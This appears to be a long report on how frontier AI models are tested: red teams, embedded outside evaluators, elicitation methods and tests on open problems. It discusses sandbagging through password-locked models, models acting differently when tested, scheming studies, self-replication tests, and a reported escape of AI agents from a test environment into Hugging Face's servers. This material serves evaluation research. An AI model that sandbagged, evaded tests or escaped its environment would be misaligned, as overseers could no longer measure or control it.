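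Critics cited this admission. Maarten Sap, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, told The New York Times that big companies were using the form of a research paper for public relations. Microsoft had a stake in OpenAI's success, and its researchers had chosen which examples to print. Outsiders could not repeat the tests, because the version Microsoft used was never released. They could give the same prompts to the GPT-4 that OpenAI did release, but that model had been trained further, so a worse drawing of a unicorn would not have proved the paper wrong.

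The researchers could have left some of their tasks unpublished, and OpenAI could have kept the early version of GPT-4 so that a few independent laboratories could test it on those tasks. As things stand, the paper shows that GPT-4 could do a surprising variety of things at least once, but not how often it could do them.

### Specialists and other testers

OpenAI invited specialists to the red team mainly to test for dangers that its own staff could not judge. A language model can write convincing laboratory instructions that would not work, or it can supply a detail that a criminal was missing, and only someone who knows the field can tell the difference. The company published the specialists' findings in general terms. It reported, for instance, that GPT-4 could save a person research time by gathering public information that was hard to find.

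OpenAI used the experts' advice to collect additional training data so that GPT-4 would refuse more requests about making dangerous chemicals. Labenz's fraud prompt, however, kept working for months. The company may have judged fraud less urgent than chemical weapons, but testers can't tell whether anyone made that judgment if they don't learn what happened to their reports.

One group of specialists, at the Alignment Research Center, tested whether GPT-4 could gather resources and copy itself to other computers without human help. It could not do so in preliminary experiments. But the group tested an earlier version of the model and had not trained it for the task, so the final version, or one with such training, might have got further. The group later became METR, the organisation that measures time horizons.

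When testing hours are limited, adding testers broadens the search but leaves each person less time to explore in depth. Suppose a newcomer needs 20 hours to learn how to prompt a model well, and a developer can pay for 600 hours of testing. If it divides them among 30 people, each will run out of time just as they finish learning. Ten people would have 40 useful hours each. One person would have 580, but nobody else would notice what that person's interests led them to overlook.

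| Testers | Hours each | Useful hours each | Useful hours in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 60 | 40 | 400 |
| 3 | 200 | 180 | 540 |
| 1 | 600 | 580 | 580 |

The 20-hour figure is invented, and modern models need less careful prompting than GPT-4 did in 2022. Still, the table suggests why Labenz could find the red team shallow even though it covered many fields. Developers can reduce this drawback of covering many fields by teaching new testers how to use the model before they start.

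Customers and specialists also notice different things. A customer who tries the model on ordinary work quickly finds out whether it would save time, but someone who makes video advertisements can't judge advice on growing a virus. A specialist can, but may write a poor prompt and conclude that the model is useless. The obvious remedy is to pair a specialist, who sets the task and judges the answer, with an experienced user, who knows how to prompt the model well.

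### From early versions to a desk in the office

Long outside testing became routine after GPT-4. OpenAI has supported independent tests of early versions of its models since then, and for GPT-5 it arranged outside assessments of hacking, deception, laboratory planning and the ability to work alone for long periods. In the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025), OpenAI lists the testers of its o3 model as the American and British AI safety institutes, METR, Apollo Research and Pattern Labs. They received both early versions and release candidates.

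Even so, many outside tests took place shortly before release and used only the nearly finished model. Apollo Research, which studies whether AI systems deceive the people in charge of them, considers this too late. Its *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that a developer's staff may use a model internally long before the public can, so harm may occur before the test. The risk also depends on how the developer monitors the model, which testers cannot learn by prompting it. And a model may recognise that it is being tested and behave differently.

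METR tried a broader kind of access for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each let METR's staff use their most capable internal models and read the models' raw reasoning, the text a model writes for itself before it answers. That July, OpenAI revealed that a group of its AI agents had escaped from a test environment and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Apollo Research argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught this, because the problem arose much earlier in development.

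In September, Amodei promised to give outside evaluators continuing access like an employee's, and Altman soon made a similar promise for OpenAI. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) describes such evaluators as people who work inside an AI company, watch models develop during training and speak directly to its staff. Anthropic also acknowledges that the field has no standards for what these evaluators may see or how they should report it, and no settled way to pay them.

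### METR at Anthropic

METR got its access first. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) reports that by 15 October the company had started giving a METR team employee-like access. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) adds that the team has six members and that Anthropic supplies their equipment and workspace. METR may publish its conclusions. Anthropic cannot veto them, but it can require METR to remove certain sensitive information. Anthropic also works with Accenture and SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, but gives its other evaluators less access and narrower rights to publish.

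Anthropic says it can't publish all the evidence about its models' safety, because some of it would help criminals or competitors. Outside evaluators can read the private evidence and tell the public what they conclude. With such access, they could have checked Anthropic's judgment that Claude Mythos Preview was not close to replacing the company's researchers.

METR has since examined a closely related question, how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research, in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Alongside it, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) covers the models Anthropic had on 15 July. METR agreed with the company that the risk of catastrophe from those models was low, but thought they might already have crossed the threshold Anthropic had set as an early warning. This conclusion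 depends on how Anthropic's researchers use the models, so somebody who could only send prompts to them would have had little chance of reaching it.

METR could state its main conclusions freely, but readers cannot check them because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it aimed to withhold confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR kept the right to disclose that redactions had occurred and whether its findings depended on them, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers therefore learn roughly how much is missing, which is more than an ordinary system card offers, but they must still rely on METR's interpretation of the evidence, much of which METR itself found open to several interpretations.

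*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) disputes that METR's assessment should be enough, arguing that METR has too few staff and is too close to the company, and that Anthropic can revoke any authority it grants. METR has disclosed that some of its employees have strong social ties to people at AI companies, and that it works from a building that also hosts some of those companies' staff. Gyges also rejects Amodei's comparison of embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks, because a bank cannot remove its supervisors.

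This criticism is strongest where METR would have to stop Anthropic from doing something, because METR has no power to do that. It is weaker against METR as a source of information, since METR published its disagreement about the early-warning threshold even though the disagreement was unwelcome, or at least inconvenient, to Anthropic.

### Four assessors at OpenAI

OpenAI's arrangement is narrower. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (16 November 2026) names four organisations, each with an agreed subject. All four publish their own findings, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for a delay.

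| Assessor | What it examines | Terms or output |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months; two public reports |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, and the systems that monitor models | Sets its own priorities within the selected run |
| Transluce | How well OpenAI's internal tests detect deception, manipulation and cheating | Six weeks on site |
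| Goodfire | What happens inside a model during training | Findings mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some published |

The details come partly from Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. The assessors can see material that no outside tester of GPT-4 had, including source code, training data and versions of a model saved during training. METR's subject is the closest to a search for surprises, because it includes failures that OpenAI's existing tests may have missed. But all four concentrate on how models behave and how the company controls them, and none has the open brief that OpenAI gave its customers in August 2022, to explore whatever the model might be able to do.

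Critics have compared the programme with what Altman promised. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, objects that only two of the assessors seem to be allowed to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal Slack. Employees can tell outsiders about things the outsiders would not think to ask about. Under Apollo Research's terms, if an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts the assessors, the assessors must involve the company before any substantive conversation.

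OpenAI told NPR that no standards exist yet for this kind of work and that it expects the relationships to deepen. Assessors can ask to speak to more employees. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the choice of assessors and notes that OpenAI admitted them voluntarily, but he thinks the terms fall short of employee-level access. He is more doubtful about Goodfire, whose role he thinks looks like contract work for OpenAI, and he cites a report that OpenAI had considered buying the company.

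Apollo Research's agreement with OpenAI is unusually clear about when the team may publish what employees tell it in private. As Mowshowitz quotes the terms, the team must either establish the point independently or have OpenAI formally confirm it. If OpenAI refuses, Apollo Research can disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. OpenAI may also ask Apollo Research to redact confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable.

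These terms partly protect the company from rumours, since an employee can be mistaken, but they also give it control over the evidence that is hardest to get any other way. Suppose an engineer tells an assessor that a model solved a task that no test covers. If the assessor has access to that model, they could settle the matter by repeating the task. If not, the public may learn only that OpenAI declined to confirm something.

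### Three dismissals

Rules about talking to evaluators were already a sensitive matter at OpenAI. By 2 October 2026 the company had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Fires Three Researchers Over Alleged Sharing of Sensitive Information* (2026) cited reports that some material might have gone to an outside AI safety organisation.

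A week later, OpenAI publicly accused the three of a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found that they broke clear policies on handling sensitive information, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). The company denied that the dismissals had to do with safety concerns or speaking out, but it did not describe what the researchers had done.

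The researchers disputed this account. Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him it had fired him over how he communicated with METR, which the company had brought in to investigate the break-in at Hugging Face. He said that talking to METR was his job and that he received no further details. Balesni had been working with other companies on keeping AI systems open to monitoring, and the researchers' letter said he was careful to remove sensitive details before sharing material. Balesni believed that OpenAI had fired the three for putting safety above its near-term interests.

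Outsiders can't settle the dispute without knowing what the researchers sent and which rules applied. Contact with METR could have been part of Korbak's job, as he said, even if a particular message broke a policy, as OpenAI said. In their letter, the three feared that the way OpenAI had communicated about the dismissals would discourage others from disagreeing openly about safety. That could happen even if every accusation was true. An employee who isn't sure why colleagues were dismissed will probably be more careful with an evaluator, and may leave out the odd result that the evaluator most needs.

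OpenAI's November agreements at least include a procedure for discussions with employees. It would help more if the company told its staff in writing, with examples, what they can share without asking. Employees would then have less reason to guess, and an evaluator could tell whether someone who withheld information was reluctant to talk or following the rules.

### How long a secret lasts

Developers have good reasons for some secrecy. A description of a new training method could help a competitor within days, and detailed findings about biological weapons could be dangerous for years. Other information loses its sensitivity quickly. In October 2022 OpenAI considered the existence of a model as strong as GPT-4 confidential enough to remove Labenz over it, but five months later the company was advertising the model.

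For findings of that kind, a delay does less damage than a redaction, because the evidence eventually reaches people who can check it. A fixed publication date matters because, if a developer can keep asking for more time, the report may come out after the developer has replaced the model, when customers can no longer use the findings and other researchers can no longer repeat the tests. Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, made a similar point about the METR arrangement. According to EconoTimes, she said that repeatable tests and expertise matter alongside access. If a developer wants outsiders to believe its evaluators, it can keep the tested version available to a second team, with the original prompts and settings, after the first team has published.

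## Finding abilities that the first tests missed

A second team can get a much higher score from the same version of a model, because scores depend partly on elicitation, meaning how the testers use the model. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic papers that evaluate AI, treats a claim about capability as applying only to the set-up tested unless the claim comes with a description of the elicitation. It cites METR's finding that, on some tasks with many steps, better elicitation made much more difference than a newer version of the model.

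### What a failed test shows

*Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes between exhibiting a capability and possessing it. A model exhibits a capability when it gives good answers to a representative set of questions. It possesses the capability if some reasonable prompt would make it do so, even if nobody has found that prompt. The prompt must not supply the ability. For example, if the task is to translate single French words, a tester may tell the model to imitate a professional translator but may not paste in a dictionary.

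Early users of GPT-3 learned by trial and error how much the prompt matters. In arr.am's *GPT-3* (2020), the blogger Arram Sabeti describes inventing a story title and an author, then having the model begin the story five times under each of four introductions. The prose was polished when the introduction called the story award-winning, but had more spelling and grammar mistakes when it said the story came from a fan-fiction website. GPT-3 continued the kind of text it was given, so it wrote badly when the introduction suggested a bad writer. The sample was small and Sabeti knew which introduction went with which story, but the result is what one would expect from a model trained to predict text.

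Gwern (2020), a pseudonymous writer who experimented heavily with GPT-3, stated the general rule in a tweet that July: "Sampling can prove the presence of knowledge but not the absence." He added that when GPT-3 failed, he nearly always eventually found a prompt and settings that worked.

Repeated failures are evidence that a model lacks an ability if the prompts differ enough, although the rule, taken literally, would never allow that conclusion because the prompt could always be to blame. Suppose a tester thinks there is a 50% chance that a model has some ability, and that if it does, any one prompt has a 40% chance of bringing it out. One failure lowers the probability that the model has the ability to about 38%, and five failures with unrelated prompts lower it to about 7%. But if all five prompts have the same flaw, they provide little more evidence than one, and the probability should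 stay close to 38%.

### Step-by-step prompting

Most early tests of GPT-3's arithmetic were flawed because they asked for the answer straight away. In *NN Inner Monologue*, Gwern dates the discovery of a better method to July 2020 and credits it to early users of OpenAI's programming interface and of AI Dungeon, a text-adventure game that ran on GPT-3. The model failed most multiplication problems when asked directly, but it could solve some of them when users wrote a scene in which a character worked through the problem step by step.

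*Prompt Programming for Large Language Models* (Reynolds and McDonell, 2021) names two of these users, Zachary Robertson and a Twitter user called KaryoKleptid. Robertson's post *you can probably amplify gpt3 directly* shows how laborious the work was. He asked GPT-3 how to add up a list of numbers by repeatedly splitting off the first one. It explained part of the method incorrectly, then recovered when he questioned it. He ran two conversations, one to pick out the first number and the other to keep the running total. GPT-3 eventually got the sum, though it had trouble with larger additions and he twice had to ask again when it didn't answer. Robertson wrote that he almost quit several times.

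One reader pasted Robertson's opening question into AI Dungeon and got a muddled reply, and Robertson told him he had probably given up too soon. Another reader worried that in such demonstrations the human does much of the work when writing the prompt. That objection has some force here because Robertson carried the numbers between the two conversations himself. His experiment is therefore better evidence that GPT-3 could do the separate steps than that it could do the whole task.

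Gwern explains that writing out the steps helps because it makes each one easier, and errors compound over a long answer. On a five-step problem, raising accuracy on each step from 90% to 99% raises overall accuracy from 59% to 95%. GPT-3 also had no memory apart from the text it was processing, so it had nowhere to keep intermediate results unless it wrote them down. It did not write out its steps unprompted because people seldom show their working in the kind of text it had learned to imitate.

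### One added sentence

Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022) later showed in *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners* that the elaborate scenes were unnecessary. They used a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had trained to follow instructions. They put "Let's think step by step" after each question, let the model write out its reasoning, and then asked it for the final answer. For this one model, the table gives the percentage of correct answers on two sets of arithmetic word problems.

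| Prompt | MultiArith | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Question alone | 17.7 | 10.4 |
| Eight examples with answers only | 33.8 | 15.6 |
| Question and the added sentence | 78.7 | 40.7 |
| Eight examples with written reasoning | 93.0 | 48.7 |

Google's PaLM improved by similar amounts, from 25.5% to 66.1% on MultiArith and from 12.5% to 43.0% on GSM8K. Smaller models gained little, as did large models on commonsense questions and easy arithmetic. The sentence therefore helped mainly on problems that needed several steps, most of which the model could already do.

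Kojima and colleagues also tried adding 15 other sentences to the MultiArith questions. "Don't think. Just feel." scored 18.8% and "Abrakadabra!" 15.5%, both close to the score for the question alone. Picking the best of 16 sentences on the same test tends to overstate its effect, but six of them scored above 70%, so the improvement cannot be due to one lucky phrase. One of the six, which told the model to split the problem into steps, came from Reynolds and McDonell's paper. That sentence had been public for more than a year before anyone measured its effect across a whole benchmark.

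The way testers collect answers can make a prompt seem to help more than it does. In a task called Coin Flip, the model reads that people flipped a coin or left it alone, then decides whether it is still heads up. Guessing would score about 50%, but the model scored 12.8% without step-by-step prompting, probably because the scoring program could not read many of its replies. When the researchers worded the request for an answer differently, the score rose to 53.8%. Step-by-step prompting raised it to about 90% with either wording, so the true gain was from chance to about 90%. On StrategyQA, a set of questions that need background knowledge, step-by-step prompting seemed to raise the score from 12.7% to 54.8%, but with the other wording the model scored 54.3% without it.

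Developers soon made the trick unnecessary. According to Gwern, they routinely trained models on written reasoning by 2023. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) dates specially trained reasoning models to around 2024. A tester who adds the sentence to a prompt today will probably gain little from it, and other methods now produce larger gains.

### Prompts and worked examples

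AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, has standardised how its staff look for missed abilities. Its protocol, *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, tells researchers to fix a baseline, run a pilot study and report the methods that failed as well as those that worked. AISI cites research in which elicitation improved performance as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute would. The methods differ enormously in price, so it makes sense to start with the cheapest.

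Rewriting the prompt takes some of the tester's time and very little computing. The tester should first read some of the failed answers, because the model may have misunderstood the question or given a right answer in the wrong format, and neither failure shows that it lacks the ability being tested. Once several quite different prompts give about the same score and the remaining errors look like real failures of ability, more rewording is unlikely to help. The tester should take the final score from questions that weren't used to choose the prompt.

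Worked examples take more time and computation, since someone has to write correct ones and the model has to process them with every question. On MultiArith, accuracy was 84.8% with two examples that included written reasoning, about 90% with four and 93.0% with eight. The tester can stop adding examples when doubling their number raises accuracy by only a point or two.

Adding examples to a prompt can also make a model perform worse. Reynolds and McDonell tested French-to-English translation on what they took to be the 13-billion-parameter GPT-3, scoring the output by its overlap with a human translation. A prompt with only the names of the two languages scored 33.3, but adding one example reduced this to 27.6, because the model treated the example as the start of a story and continued it. OpenAI's format, which they reproduced, scored 18.7 without examples and 27.9 with ten. They concluded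 that examples often just help a model identify which familiar task to perform, and that a clear description can do this more efficiently.

### More attempts

If a model succeeds in 5% of independent attempts, the chance of at least one success in 20 attempts is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. With 59 attempts, it reaches 95%. Repeating the test this way takes 20 or 59 times as much computing as a single attempt, and every result must be checked.

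For some tasks, one success is enough, because the user can see which attempt worked and ignore the others. This is true of a criminal trying to break into a server, a programmer with automated tests, and a mathematician with a program that checks proofs. But for a patient who gets 20 different diagnoses and cannot tell which is right, or a company whose software agent sends 19 wrong payments for each correct one, the relevant figure is the 5% success rate on a single attempt.

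The calculation can also fail if the 5% is an average over many tasks. If the model has a 5% chance on every task, 20 attempts at each would solve about 64% of them. But if it always solves one task in 20 and never solves the rest, repeated attempts won't solve any more tasks. Testers can tell the two cases apart by recording which tasks the model solved on each attempt.

When nobody can check the answers, testers can sometimes collect many answers to the same question and take the most common one. This raised PaLM's score on GSM8K from 43.0% to 70.1% in Kojima and colleagues' comparison. The method works if the right answer appears more often than any single wrong answer, which is unlikely when the model is right only 5% of the time.

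The number of attempts a tester needs depends on the lowest success rate that would matter. After 59 independent failures with no successes, a tester can be 95% confident that the success rate is below 5%. If even a 1% success rate would be dangerous, the tester needs 299 such failures to be 95% confident that the rate is below 1%.

### More time on each attempt

Testers usually limit how many tokens a model may use on a task, including those it uses for reasoning and trying things out. Raising the limit used to make little difference because models got stuck early. In March 2026, AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* presented evidence that this had changed, at least for hacking. In tests that AISI ran alongside Irregular, which also evaluates models' hacking skills, recent models could make good use of 10 to 50 times the usual number of tokens. Raising the limit from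 10 million to 50 million tokens allowed models to solve an additional 8% or so of AISI's tasks.

AISI's *More compute, more capability* extends this work to other fields. Increasing the budget from one million to 10 million tokens raised performance on software engineering tasks by about 25%. AISI also estimated time horizons on hacking tasks, using a success rate of 80% instead of METR's standard of about half. For the best models tested, the horizon was about two hours with 2.5 million tokens and 14 hours with 50 million. The horizon also appeared to grow about 60% faster from one model to the next at the larger budget, so testing only at the smaller one would have underestimated both the models' abilities and the pace of progress.

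Extra time does not help on every task. On HealthBench, a test of medical questions, every model stopped improving within its usual budget. AISI sees the largest gains where a model can check its own work, for instance by running a program or trying an exploit.

A long task can outgrow the amount of text a model can take in at once, so raising the limit is not enough. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) therefore had the model summarise its earlier work whenever the text passed 130,000 tokens. The model could submit up to 999 answers on each attempt, and a second model ended the attempt if three or more submissions in a row meant the same thing. If any correct submission counts, a model could pass a multiple-choice test by guessing, so this method suits tasks where a lucky guess is very unlikely.

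AISI's runs with a limit of 50 million tokens cost about $10 on average and never more than $60. Testing becomes expensive because it involves running many tasks several times each, and because the token budget must double for each roughly equal gain in percentage points of success rate. In AISI's hypothetical example, a model succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and 30% with 50 million. On the same trend, another 25 points would take 1.25 billion tokens, or about $250 per run at AISI's average cost.

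Irregular suggests tracking the cost per success, which is the cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. It normally falls as the budget grows, then rises once the extra tokens go mostly to runs that won't succeed. AISI recommends the low point as a good place to stop, which is sensible for a customer but risky in a search for dangerous abilities. In AISI's illustration, a success takes at most 40 million tokens with the small budget and at least 117 million with the large one, if failed runs use their whole allowance. A tester who chose the small budget would report a 5% success rate and miss the 30% rate reached with the large one. AISI's other rule, which treats a score as a lower bound while scores are still rising with the budget, is safer. AISI is also working to define a "minimum informative budget" beyond which a model stops solving harder tasks.

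Many short runs can also work better than one long run that uses the same total number of tokens. If the imaginary model had an independent 5% chance of solving any given task in each run of 2 million tokens, 25 runs would succeed at least once 72% of the time, compared with 30% for a single run of 50 million. But short runs cannot finish a task that needs a long one. With a budget below 30 million tokens, no model completed The Last Ones, a simulated attack that AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. Testers with enough tokens should try both approaches.

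### Tools

AISI gives models tools such as a command line, a Python interpreter or internet access. It also places them inside *scaffolds*, programs that guide them through repeated rounds of work, and has several copies criticise one another. Most of the cost is the time engineers spend connecting the tools, keeping the model inside a secure environment and reading the records of failed runs. If a faulty connection makes 30% of the tasks impossible, even a perfect model will score only 70%, and the failures will appear in the report as the model's own.

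How much effort testers should put into building tools for a model depends on whose use the test is meant to represent. AISI matches its effort to the skill, knowledge and computing power of particular kinds of malicious users. A lone amateur will probably use whatever tools come with the product, while a government could employ a team to build better ones. Testers can stop when the model has the tools that such a user would have and they have confirmed from the records that the tools work. The score then measures the model and its tools together, so it should not be compared with the score of another model tested without tools.

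### Fine-tuning and the password experiment

*Fine-tuning* is further training on a particular task. It usually takes the most resources of these methods because it requires access to the model's weights and either good examples to imitate or a reliable way to score answers. It can also produce lower scores than a good prompt. Kojima and colleagues cite a score of 33% on GSM8K for a GPT-3 model fine-tuned on the task, while a later version scored 40.7% with one sentence added to the prompt.

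Fine-tuning matters most when a model may have an ability that ordinary prompts don't bring out. Greenblatt and colleagues mention models that gave worse answers to users who said they were uneducated. A future model might also perform badly on purpose during a test, which researchers call *sandbagging*. Few natural cases of hidden abilities are known well enough to study, so the team created artificial ones.

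The researchers trained models to answer well when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model when it did not. For programming, a 7-billion-parameter model from the Chinese company DeepSeek learned to copy the poor answers of Pythia-1B, a far smaller model. The researchers then tried to recover the hidden ability without using the password. Because they knew how well each model did with the password, they could measure how much of the ability they had missed.

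Fine-tuning on good answers worked well. For tasks with long answers, such as programs or mathematical solutions, a single example was often enough to recover most of the ability, and 512 examples were not much better than four. Multiple-choice questions needed a few hundred examples, perhaps because a one-letter answer gives a model little to learn from. Training on some areas of mathematics also unlocked the others, even when the researchers had used a different password for each area.

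It failed in four situations, each of which could arise with a frontier model:

- The model had trouble imitating the examples. When the task was to explain the mistake in a piece of code, even good reference answers left it well short of its performance with the password.
- The examples were often wrong. Models trained on answers from Llama 7B, a weaker model, did better than Llama 7B itself but stayed below their own ceiling, however many examples they saw.
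- The examples came from a field in which the researchers had not hidden anything, and this did little to unlock the others.
- There were no examples, only a score for each answer. The team then used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model's own successes. This recovered most of the programming ability but did worse on mathematics, where the model started out imitating Pythia-1B and hardly ever produced a correct solution to reward.

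The result for weak examples matters for real safety tests. Greenblatt and colleagues point out that Anthropic had looked for dangerous biological and hacking skills in Claude 3 by training it on answers from an earlier Claude. If Claude 3 was much better than the earlier model, this method could have underestimated its skills. The same problem will arise whenever a model is more capable than the people who write its training examples.

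A password is also an unusually simple lock, and the team had trained the strong model for each task before hiding its skill, which probably made the skill easier to recover. In a small experiment with models that had the lock from the start of training, unlocking took two to four times as many examples. One example may therefore not be enough for an ability hidden for some other reason. A later study, *The Elicitation Game* (2025), used a different way of hiding abilities and also found that fine-tuning worked best.

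Testers usually stop when further examples no longer improve the score on new questions, but the Llama result shows that a score can level off far below what the model can do. A second set of examples from a better source is therefore worth trying before giving up. A long course of training can lead to the opposite error, because the model may have learned the skill during the test. The result is then better evidence of what an owner of the weights could add than of what the model could already do.

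### When to test again

Developers do not use every method on every ability, so they need a rule for deciding which results to investigate further. Many have published safety frameworks, which are policies on how they will find and handle dangerous capabilities. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one with two stages of testing. If preliminary tests cannot rule out a hazardous ability, the developer tests for it again in more depth, with better prompts, fine-tuning and tools. A model built for a particular language, such as Arabic or Hindi, may have to be tested in that language.

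The assessment gives this framework half marks for elicitation because it names suitable methods but does not show that they would match a malicious user's efforts. The two-stage rule also has a gap. The detailed tests take place only if the preliminary ones find something, so a poor prompt at the first stage can prevent the second. GPT-3 scored 17.7% on MultiArith when asked directly, and a developer who took that as proof of weakness would never have tried the added sentence. Running the detailed tests on a few randomly chosen abilities that looked absent would show how often the preliminary tests miss one.

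Results can also go out of date even if the model doesn't change. A model may succeed at tasks it once failed after someone publishes a better prompt or a new tool. Falling prices have a similar effect, because a hobbyist may be able to afford next year what only a government can afford now. A score that is expensive to obtain today may therefore show what ordinary users will get later. AISI also sees elicitation experiments as a possible low-cost way to forecast the abilities of future models.

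### Does it take a million users?

Amodei thinks that some abilities become apparent only once a million people have the model, and the history of GPT-3 seems to support him. In *Chain-of-thought reasoning*, Matuschak counts 19 months between the GPT-3 paper and the academic paper that introduced step-by-step prompting under the name "chain-of-thought". He suggests that developers may not be able to evaluate models reliably before release. Bowman also dates the discovery of this kind of prompting to several months after GPT-3 became widely available.

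But the 19 months is how long academics took to publish the method. According to Gwern, a small circle of enthusiasts had found it in July 2020, about two months after the GPT-3 paper. After the release, these users knew about the ability, but most of the people judging the model did not. An organised trial with a few dozen such users, and someone to collect their results, might have worked better than a public release that nobody was monitoring.

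The kind of tester can matter more than the number. Suppose that one ordinary user in 10,000 would try a particular approach. A group of 300 would have a 3% chance of including such a person, while a million users almost certainly would. If the developer instead recruited 300 people from a population in which one in 50 would try it, the chance would be more than 99%. Both rates are invented. A developer also can't know whom to recruit for an ability that nobody has imagined, so Amodei is probably right about those abilities.

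More recent discoveries may not have required a crowd either. AISI and Irregular learned how much hacking ability they had been missing by giving released models a larger budget, which any developer could have done before release. Gwern's *‘inner monologue (AI)’ directory* lists a 2026 article in which the journalist Kelsey Piper reports that AI identified her from only 150 words. Piper has years of signed articles online, so people who have published little may be harder to identify. A developer could measure this before release by testing the model on unpublished drafts from a few dozen writers, both well known and obscure.

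When users discover an ability after release, the risk depends on what the ability is. Nobody was harmed when GPT-3 turned out to be better at arithmetic than its first scores implied. But someone who discovers that a model can hack may intend to use that ability, and would then have no reason to tell the developer. Finding it also takes little skill if all it requires is spending $10 on a run instead of $1. It therefore seems reasonable for developers to spend most of their elicitation budget on the few abilities that could do serious damage, and to let users discover the harmless ones.

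## Testing models on unsolved problems

Better elicitation can't raise a score much when it is already close to 100%, as on FrontierMath by September 2026, so developers also test their models on problems that nobody has solved. Contamination is much less of a worry with these problems because a model cannot have memorised a solution that does not exist. Testers can also choose problems as hard as they like.

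Unsolved problems have no answer key. Someone has to work out whether a proposed solution is right and whether it is new, which can take far longer than running the model. A model's failure is also harder to interpret than a failure on an exam, because nobody knows how difficult the problem is.

### Choosing the problems

Famous unsolved problems are poor tests of models that cannot yet solve them, though they are tempting because any success will matter. Until November 2026, no model or mathematician had proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed, so failed attempts did not distinguish strong models from weak ones.

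In *Yes, Claude can do Nine Loops*, the former physicist Matt von Hippel (2026) describes choosing a problem more carefully. He wanted one he knew was hard because he had tried something similar himself. He also preferred a heavy calculation to a proof, since nobody can tell how hard an idea is to find until someone finds it. He challenged AI companies to do a calculation in theoretical particle physics that researchers understood in principle but that seemed out of reach in practice. Anthropic's Claude did it within a month. Anthropic published his account on its website, and a company that had tried and failed would have had little reason to publish anything.

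An outside group can avoid that problem by fixing the whole list. In First Proof, a challenge from early 2026, leading mathematicians set ten research-level problems that they had solved without yet publishing the solutions. OpenAI ran an internal model on all ten and published its attempts in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026). Failures were informative because solutions existed, and anyone could count them because the list was fixed at ten. But ten problems give only a rough measure of ability, since a model that can solve half of all such problems could solve as few as two or as many as eight of the ten.

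### A failure that produced a theorem

A model may also solve something other than the problem it was given. *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (Anthropic, 2026) describes how a staff member told an unreleased version of Claude to "take a real stab at the Riemann hypothesis". The hypothesis holds that the zeros of the Riemann zeta function (the inputs at which it equals zero) all lie on a single line, apart from a well-understood set. Mathematicians had proved this for at least 41.6% of the zeros. Claude did not prove the hypothesis, but it raised that figure to 67.2%.

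*Anthropic内部神秘模型在黎曼猜想上取得突破* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site ifeng, gives more detail on the run. The employee, Jarred Sumner, was not a mathematician. Claude first tried 650 ideas, and all failed. Sumner told it to try again, and it spent a day and a half coordinating about 60 copies of itself, which wrote hundreds of programs and reviewed one another's work. Sumner left the mathematics to the model and mostly sent encouragement. The two sessions used 31 million output tokens.

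If Sumner had stopped after the first session, he would have recorded another failure on a problem nobody has solved. A test that counted only a proof of the hypothesis would have scored both sessions as failures. Testers working on open problems therefore need to read the model's intermediate work and have access to someone who can recognise a valuable partial result. In this case, two mathematicians at Anthropic studied and validated the paper, and two outside experts, Brian Conrey and Dan Goldston, examined it. Claude also wrote a computer-checkable version of the proof.

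### What proof software checks

Most of the computer-checked proofs of 2026 use Lean, a programming language for mathematics. A person or machine writes out every step of the proof, and a program checks that each one follows from earlier steps or accepted axioms. The program therefore rejects fluent but wrong arguments that a human referee might accept.

People still have to check that the formal statement means what it is intended to mean. If someone defined "prime" so that no number qualified, Lean would accept a proof that every prime is even. This check is usually short, even when the proof is long, because a reader needs to examine only the statement and its definitions.

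Anthropic's *A 2ᵒ⁽ⁿ⁾ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) is a good example of both parts. A 3-SAT problem is a list of conditions on *n* variables, each of which can be true or false. Every condition involves three variables, and the task is to determine whether some choice of values satisfies them all. Trying every choice takes 2ⁿ steps. The Exponential Time Hypothesis held that no method could escape this kind of growth. More exactly, it held that for some constant δ greater than zero,

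steps needed in the worst case ≥ 2^(δn)

Claude found a method that takes 2ᵒ⁽ⁿ⁾ steps, where o(n) is a quantity that becomes negligible compared with n as n grows. The exponent eventually falls below δn for every δ, so the hypothesis is false. The method also counts how many choices of values satisfy the conditions, which is a harder problem.

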